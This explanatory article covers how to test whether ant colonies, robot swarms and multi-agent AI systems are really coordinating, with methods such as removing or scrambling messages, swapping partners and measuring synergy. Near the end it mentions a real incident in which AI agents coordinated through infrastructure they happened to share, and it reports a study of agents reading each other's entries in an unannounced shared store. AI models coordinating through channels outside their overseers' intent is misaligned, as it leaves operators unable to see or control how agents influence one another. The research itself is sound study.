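In field experiments, Melanie Moses and colleagues at the University of New Mexico offered harvester ants scattered or piled seeds. They used what they saw to write a foraging program with adjustable settings, such as how readily a searcher gives up and how likely it is to return to its last find. This program, the central-place foraging algorithm, later served as the baseline for the LLM-Foraging study. In 2015, Joshua Hecker and Moses reported evolving the settings in a simulation that included sensing errors, then transferring them to small wheeled robots. The best settings depended on the errors. Communication was more useful when the robots' information was reliable and the targets were in tight clusters. When clusters varied in size, it was better for each robot to rely more on its own memory.

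From 2016 to 2019 the university and NASA ran the Swarmathon, a student contest with the same task. Teams programmed robots to find tagged targets in an outdoor arena and take them to a collection zone, without a map or advance knowledge of how the targets would be arranged. Some teams' code ran on identical robots at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, while other teams competed only in simulation. Because the two groups were made up of different teams, the rankings cannot be used to measure how much a given program's performance dropped between simulation and physical robots.

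Controllers may rank differently in simulation and on real robots, even when they are all tested under the same rules. In 2014 Gianpiero Francesca, Mauro Birattari and colleagues compared two automatic methods of designing controllers for e-puck robots on two tasks, gathering in one place and foraging. One method evolved a neural network, and the other assembled a finite-state machine from ready-made behaviours. The neural networks did better in simulation, but the finite-state machines did better on the real robots. The researchers attributed the reversal to flexible controllers adapting to details that exist only in the simulator. Joyner, the evolved ant with 13 states, similarly adapted to the corners of a single trail.

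### Collisions, position errors and missing marks

Robots lose performance partly because they take up space. Yin and colleagues tested only whether their robots could get through, not whether they could match the ants' rate of flow along the road, because ants can climb over one another and the robots were rigid. The collection zone is another bottleneck. If each robot needs 15 seconds to enter the zone, unload and leave, the zone can handle four deliveries per minute. With three-minute trips, 12 robots are enough to reach that limit. In a simulation where robots can overlap, 24 robots would deliver twice as much as 12, but real robots would deliver no more, and probably less once they start blocking one another.

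A robot also has only an estimate of its position. A SWARM ant counts its steps exactly, so its stored position is correct after any number of turns. If a robot's heading is off by 5 degrees on a straight 20-metre trip, it ends up about 1.7 metres to one side. If it reports a find to a second robot with an independent error of the same size, the second robot will typically miss by about 2.5 metres. If the second robot's camera recognises targets only within half a metre, it will not see the pile and will have to search again. Shared information therefore loses value faster than private memory as errors grow, which fits what Hecker and Moses found.

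The third difficulty is that robots have no practical equivalent of pheromone. A few researchers have had robots lay and smell alcohol, but most use substitutes. Robots that run the central-place foraging algorithm can read its shared list only at the collection zone, so unlike ants, they cannot come across a trail while travelling. Simon Garnier and colleagues (2013) used an overhead projector to draw a trail of light behind each small robot, and the robots followed these trails through a maze of corridors. Like ants, the robots tended to take the branch that turned least from their direction of travel. They did this without being able to measure angles, which suggests that ants need not measure them either. The robots made their own decisions, but their trails depended on the projector and a camera that tracked every robot.

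### Which results depend on the grid

The effects of feedback are the most consistent across simulations, real ants and robots. Like simulated colonies, real ants settle on one of two options, magnify small differences and get trapped by early choices. Garnier's robots also settled on shared routes. The exact size of these effects is less consistent, since the strength of a trail depends on the species, the floor and the ants' willingness to follow it. Shiraishi and colleagues cite a study in which only 18 per cent of *Tetramorium impurum* ants reached the food by following a trail, and 9 per cent without a leader. Trails are much more effective in a game whose ants follow every mark they sense.

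Simple physical strategies also work both for real ants and in simulation. The crazy ants' load gets through the maze by sliding along walls, and following walls raised Hall of Dreams' score in SWARM before its trails worked. Both strategies depend on contact, which a robot can sense with a bumper, rather than on knowing the exact number of steps to the nest.

Codes that rely on exact marks are the most fragile. Ants in the ICFP game can mark their distance from the nest in a repeating cycle of three values because each cell holds its mark perfectly and the next ant reads it without error. If one mark is missing or misread, an ant may turn the wrong way. In SWARM, an ant can work out which way the food lies from a difference of one unit between neighbouring cells, which noise in a real sensor could easily hide.

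Results on colony size need the most cautious interpretation in simulations where units can share a cell, such as SWARM and Shiraishi and colleagues' model, because extra ants never cause the queues that extra robots do. The ICFP game allows only one ant per cell, so it is closer to a robot arena in this respect.

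## How to test whether a group is coordinating

A group can score well with almost no coordination, as SWARM's ants did before their trails worked. Units can also do well by repeating a sequence of moves memorised in training, or act alike because they all respond to the same cue. For example, if every ant heads home when the light fades, the colony looks well organised, but each ant would have done the same alone.

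### Winning battles without looking

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each unit sees only part of a small battle. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the units needed to see anything by training "blind" units, given only the time and their own ID number, and comparing them with units that received the usual observations. The blind units did as well as the others in several battles and failed to learn a good strategy in only four.

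They managed this because each battle began with the same units in nearly the same places and then unfolded in nearly the same way. A controller could store a script, such as "unit 3 walks east for four ticks and then shoots enemy 2". The script might include well-timed teamwork, such as several units firing at one enemy, but the controller learned this in training, and no unit reacted to any other during the battle.

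Ellis and colleagues responded with a new version, SMACv2, in which the unit types and starting positions vary at random from battle to battle. They also gave each type of unit its true sight and attack range. Blind units failed to learn a good strategy for any battle in SMACv2.

Another problem was that units could see so far that teammates mostly saw the same things. Ellis and colleagues added a variant in which only the first unit to spot an enemy can keep seeing it, so its teammates have to work out where the enemy is from that unit's behaviour. Standard training methods struggled in this variant, although they nearly solved some of the same battles when every unit could see the enemies.

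Randomised battles rule out memorised scripts, but units may still win without using what their teammates know. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) audited 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. They measured how much one unit's history helps to predict a teammate's next action after accounting for everything the teammate has seen, so cues visible to both units don't count. One unit's history helped to predict a teammate's action in six of nine maps based on the old StarCraft challenge and two of three based on the new one. The redesign may therefore not have made units rely more on each other's information, though three maps are too few to settle this.

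Memory improved the scores in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) similarly reports that many common benchmarks require neither reasoning over time nor acting on what the agents observe. But the audit's results come from two common training methods, and a better method might use information that these ignored.

### Comparing the group with independent agents

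An obvious check is to compare the group with the same number of agents that cannot influence one another. Suppose a lone ant finds a hidden pile within 1,000 ticks in 10 per cent of runs. Ten ants searching independently would find it in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, of runs. A colony of ten that succeeds 65 per cent of the time therefore shows no sign of coordination, even though it does far better than one ant. A rate of 85 per cent would suggest that the ants divide up the ground, while 45 per cent would suggest that they search the same places or get in each other's way.

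If the score is the amount of food delivered, the baseline for a group of ten ants has to come from running all ten on one map with their responses to one another switched off. Adding up ten solo runs is wrong because if each ant brings home 5 pieces alone, the total is 50, even if the map holds only 30.

### Removing or scrambling messages

If agents communicate, the experimenter can test whether communication helps by removing the channel. A colony that delivers 90 pieces with trails and 60 without them gains 30 from its trails. Waggle used silent agents as a control, and the comparison showed that plain messages could lower the score.

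The effect of removing the communication channel can depend on whether the experimenter does it before or after training. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, point out that neural networks often react badly to unfamiliar input. A network that has always received messages may fail when they go blank, even if they never contained anything useful. Training a new group without the channel avoids this problem, but that group may reach the same score by learning a fixed convention. An equal score therefore doesn't prove that the original agents ignored their messages.

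Scrambling removes the information from messages but still delivers them. Suppose a scout sees whether food lies to the left or the right and sends a message to its partner, which then always finds the food. The experimenter replaces each message with one from another game picked at random. The partner still receives a familiar kind of message, but it is wrong half the time, so success falls to 50 per cent. If success stays at 100 per cent, the partner must be finding the food in some other way.

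The same test works for trails. The experimenter can replace a colony's pheromone map with one from a run where the food was somewhere else. If the ants deliver just as much food, the trails were not helping by showing where it was, though they may have helped by drawing ants away from the nest.

### Signalling without listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. They showed that signalling can occur without listening, using a game in which two neural networks each chose an action and a table gave the points for every combination. The table changed at random every round. Both networks could see it, and they could exchange messages before acting without losing points.

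Altering one network's message barely changed the other network's choice in 89 per cent of games with two possible actions each, and in 99.9 per cent of games with eight. The messages still looked like communication because they clearly revealed the sender's next action.

They then trained new networks, replacing every message with a random one before delivery so that the messages could not help. The senders' original messages still matched their own actions as closely as before. The match was a side effect of each network using the same internal layers to choose its actions and its messages. When the researchers used separate networks for actions and messages, the match almost disappeared.

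The receivers had little to gain from the messages, because they could predict the other network's action about as well from the table. The two networks' interests also partly conflicted, so ants in a colony would have more to gain from listening. The accidental match could still occur in a colony where the same network chooses both movements and marks.

To detect whether an ant is listening, the experimenter has to change only the message. Suppose the ant turns left with a probability of 0.9 when the message is "left" and 0.2 when it is "right". Changing the message then changes the probability by 0.7. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, the message has no effect, however accurate it is. Listening may not help the ant, since it could be following outdated reports.

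### Changing the size of the group

A larger group can do better without any coordination. In the example with the hidden pile, ten independent ants succeed 65 per cent of the time and 20 succeed 88 per cent of the time. The second ten add much less than the first, even though the ants don't interfere with one another. A group's results at each size therefore need to be compared with the success rate of the same number of independent ants, rather than with a rate that rises in proportion to group size.

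Output per ant is more revealing than total output. If each ant delivers an average of 2 pieces of food in a colony of 20 and 4 in a colony of 100, the ants must be helping one another, since independent ants could not deliver more each just by being in a larger colony. Perhaps only the larger colony can maintain a trail. A fall in output per ant is harder to interpret, because crowding, a shortage of food or poor coordination could cause it.

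### Changing the partners

Replacing the partners tests whether a group relies on habits that only its members share. In Cat & Dog, one of the minimal games that Hayler and colleagues used, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either of them can end the game and receive a point or less.

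If both players know that light "on" means cat, they earn 10 points every time. Two strangers who rely on the light are as likely to disagree as to agree about its meaning, so they average 0. They should instead remove the wall, which guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat and did well when paired with a copy of itself, but in one game GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog and guessed wrong. Each model had reasoned that its own convention was the natural one.

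More capable models didn't reliably do better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo 3 32B, found the safe choice that several stronger ones missed. When the agents were also told to avoid arbitrary conventions, they consistently removed the wall.

In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), a signalling game for language models, pairs of different models did consistently worse than pairs of the same model. Unfamiliar partners can do better if they agree on conventions in advance. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, agents playing the card game Hanabi received a written description of human players' conventions and then outperformed earlier methods when playing with an unfamiliar program.

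A lower score with new partners is evidence that the partners mattered, because an agent that ignores its partner loses nothing when a similar one takes its place. It doesn't mean that the original group failed to coordinate. If the score stays the same, the agents may be good at working with anyone or may not be working together at all. Replacing the partner with one that does nothing helps to tell these cases apart, since only an agent that was relying on its partner would do worse.

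### Measuring synergy

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for coordination in the record of the agents' actions. His method uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information that two agents' actions give about an outcome has up to three parts: redundant information, which either action provides; unique information, which only one of them provides; and synergistic information, which is available only when both actions are known.

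Suppose two units each toss a coin to decide whether to press a button, and a gate opens only if both press.

- The gate opens a quarter of the time, which amounts to 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Knowing both actions removes all of it.
- Knowing one action removes 0.31 bits. If that unit did not press, the gate is certainly shut, and if it did, the chance is one half.
- A common rule counts the smaller of the two individual amounts as redundant. Here both are 0.31, so 0.31 bits are redundant and nothing is unique.
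- The remaining 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits are synergistic.

Researchers disagree about how to define redundancy, and Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accept that no definition is best for every purpose. Under a definition that gives zero redundancy at the gate, synergy would be 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits, less than half as much.

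The gate also shows that synergy is not the same as coordination. The two units act on independent coin tosses, so the synergy comes from the way the gate works. If they learned to press every time, they would coordinate perfectly, but the gate would always be open, leaving no uncertainty to measure. Synergy is also a poor measure of coordination in tasks like SwarmBench's Synchronization, where agents succeed by all doing the same thing, which makes their actions redundant.

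Riedl tracks a group over time and measures how well the agents' current guesses jointly predict what happens next. In his task, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They don't know how many agents there are or what the others guessed, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 64. If all ten say 6, the total is 60, and if all ten say 7, it is 70, so identical agents keep alternating between too low and too high. The group succeeds if, for example, four say 7 and six say 6.

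Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. He compared the results with shuffled records, in which he mixed up which agent made which guess or shifted each agent's guesses in time. Synergy was higher than in the shuffled records under all three prompts. The third prompt also produced the most distinct roles, and it was the only one under which the guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error.

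The evidence has weak points. In one of the tests, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups showed a significant result, fewer than the 5 per cent or so expected by chance, so the finding depends on pooling all the groups. The three prompts did not lead to significantly different success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the two together did. The feedback links the agents because it depends on everyone's guesses, so Riedl also compared the groups with baselines that involve no coordination, and reports that these do not explain the synergy. He notes that he used a single task, and he doesn't claim that ten agents do better than one.

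### Four agents that did not know they shared a store

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), by Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland, uses an intervention instead. It is a good model for other experiments because it removes one thing at a time and repeats the result in a second version of the software. A real incident in July 2026, in which AI agents coordinated through infrastructure they happened to share, motivated the study.

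In each run, four copies of a model received short arithmetic tasks and a store for saving notes. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. Two of the agents had tasks that depended on each other's results. In one run, one had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and the other those of 861298, which gives 34. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326. Neither had the other's number, so each could get the right answer only by finding its partner's result in the store.

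Abrahamsson and colleagues then varied two things. In the private version, each agent had its own store, with the same prompt and commands. In another, they removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting". A second researcher in the group rebuilt the software from a written description, and the team fixed the design of this comparison before collecting any data. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the original software first and the rebuilt software second.

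| Store | Told to check again | Runs with a read of another agent's entry, of 50 | Runs in which both partners were right, of 50 | Runs in which a partner saved a result, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 | 50 and 50 |
| Shared | No | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 28 and 23 |
| Private | Yes | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Private | No | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 27 and 20 |

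The agents had no joint successes when the store was private, so they had been using each other's results when it was shared. They saved results about as often when nobody else could see them, which suggests they were keeping notes for themselves rather than sending messages. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, the study shows listening, but not that any agent intended to signal.

The step-by-step records show why one ordinary sentence mattered so much. Every agent looked in the store at the start, when it was empty. With the sentence, 99 of 100 partners in the original software looked again after the other agent had saved its result, compared with none without it.

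Other models failed for a different reason. Claude Sonnet 5 could use a partner's result but rarely saved anything itself. Both partners succeeded in none of 50 runs in one version of the software and one of 50 in the other. When the researchers put the needed values in the store beforehand, it succeeded in 48 and 50 runs.

Counting reads can overstate coordination. In an earlier round with different wording, agents running GPT-5 nano read another agent's entry in 17 of 50 runs. In most of these, an agent had saved something under a name such as "calc", another agent had overwritten it, and the first agent read it back believing it was its own. When the researchers counted only reads of names the reader had not used itself, two runs remained.

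The tasks were small, every agent in a run used the same model, and the task text gave the missing value a name, which indicated what to look for. The wording of the prompts also mattered, and with the second researcher's own prompts, both of GPT-6 Astra's partners were right in only 13 of 50 runs.

### When is coordination "emergent"?

Coordination can be emergent even when a programmer designs the rules, if "emergent" only means that no unit or central controller plans the order. Wilensky, for example, decided how an ant reacts to a smell but not where the trails would run. Others reserve the word for behaviour that nobody built in, which is harder to show when a reward or a prompt has shaped the agents.

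A reward can select a behaviour the designer chose in advance, such as the marking in the *Ant Colony* project, or one the designer did not plan, such as the shelters in hide-and-seek.

Prompts raise the same question. The final instructions for GPT-4o's ants included an order to leave marks, and Riedl's third prompt hinted at a strategy. Abrahamsson and colleagues call their agents' coordination "unprompted", meaning that nobody told the agents to collaborate or informed them that they shared a store. But the coordination appeared or disappeared depending on a sentence in the prompt, so "unprompted" is accurate only in this narrow sense.

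Language models may also have learned the behaviour in training. In one experiment, pairs of models repeatedly chose names and earned a reward if their choices matched, until the whole group used the same name. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that models recalling this well-known game from their training data could produce the same result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that the agents have to adapt to whatever names they meet, and that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model stops following the prompt literally.

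A model may have learned from its training data to repeat whichever name last worked, but that rule doesn't determine which name a group will settle on. If different names win in otherwise identical runs, the choice comes from the order in which the agents met. If the same name wins every time, a bias shared by all copies of the model is the simpler explanation.

Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task, regardless of where the behaviour came from. This makes the claim testable, but the researcher still has to choose which parts, outcome and time span to measure. The criterion also can't identify coordination by itself, because the two coin-tossing units at the gate meet it without coordinating.

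Researchers learn more by testing separately whether the result depends on interaction and where each agent's behaviour came from. For GPT-6 Astra, making the store private showed that the joint successes depended on interaction, and deleting the sentence from the prompt showed that the second look at the store came from the prompt. The source of the habit of saving results is less obvious, because all the models had the same instructions, yet the partners running Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved a result in 100 runs of the original software.
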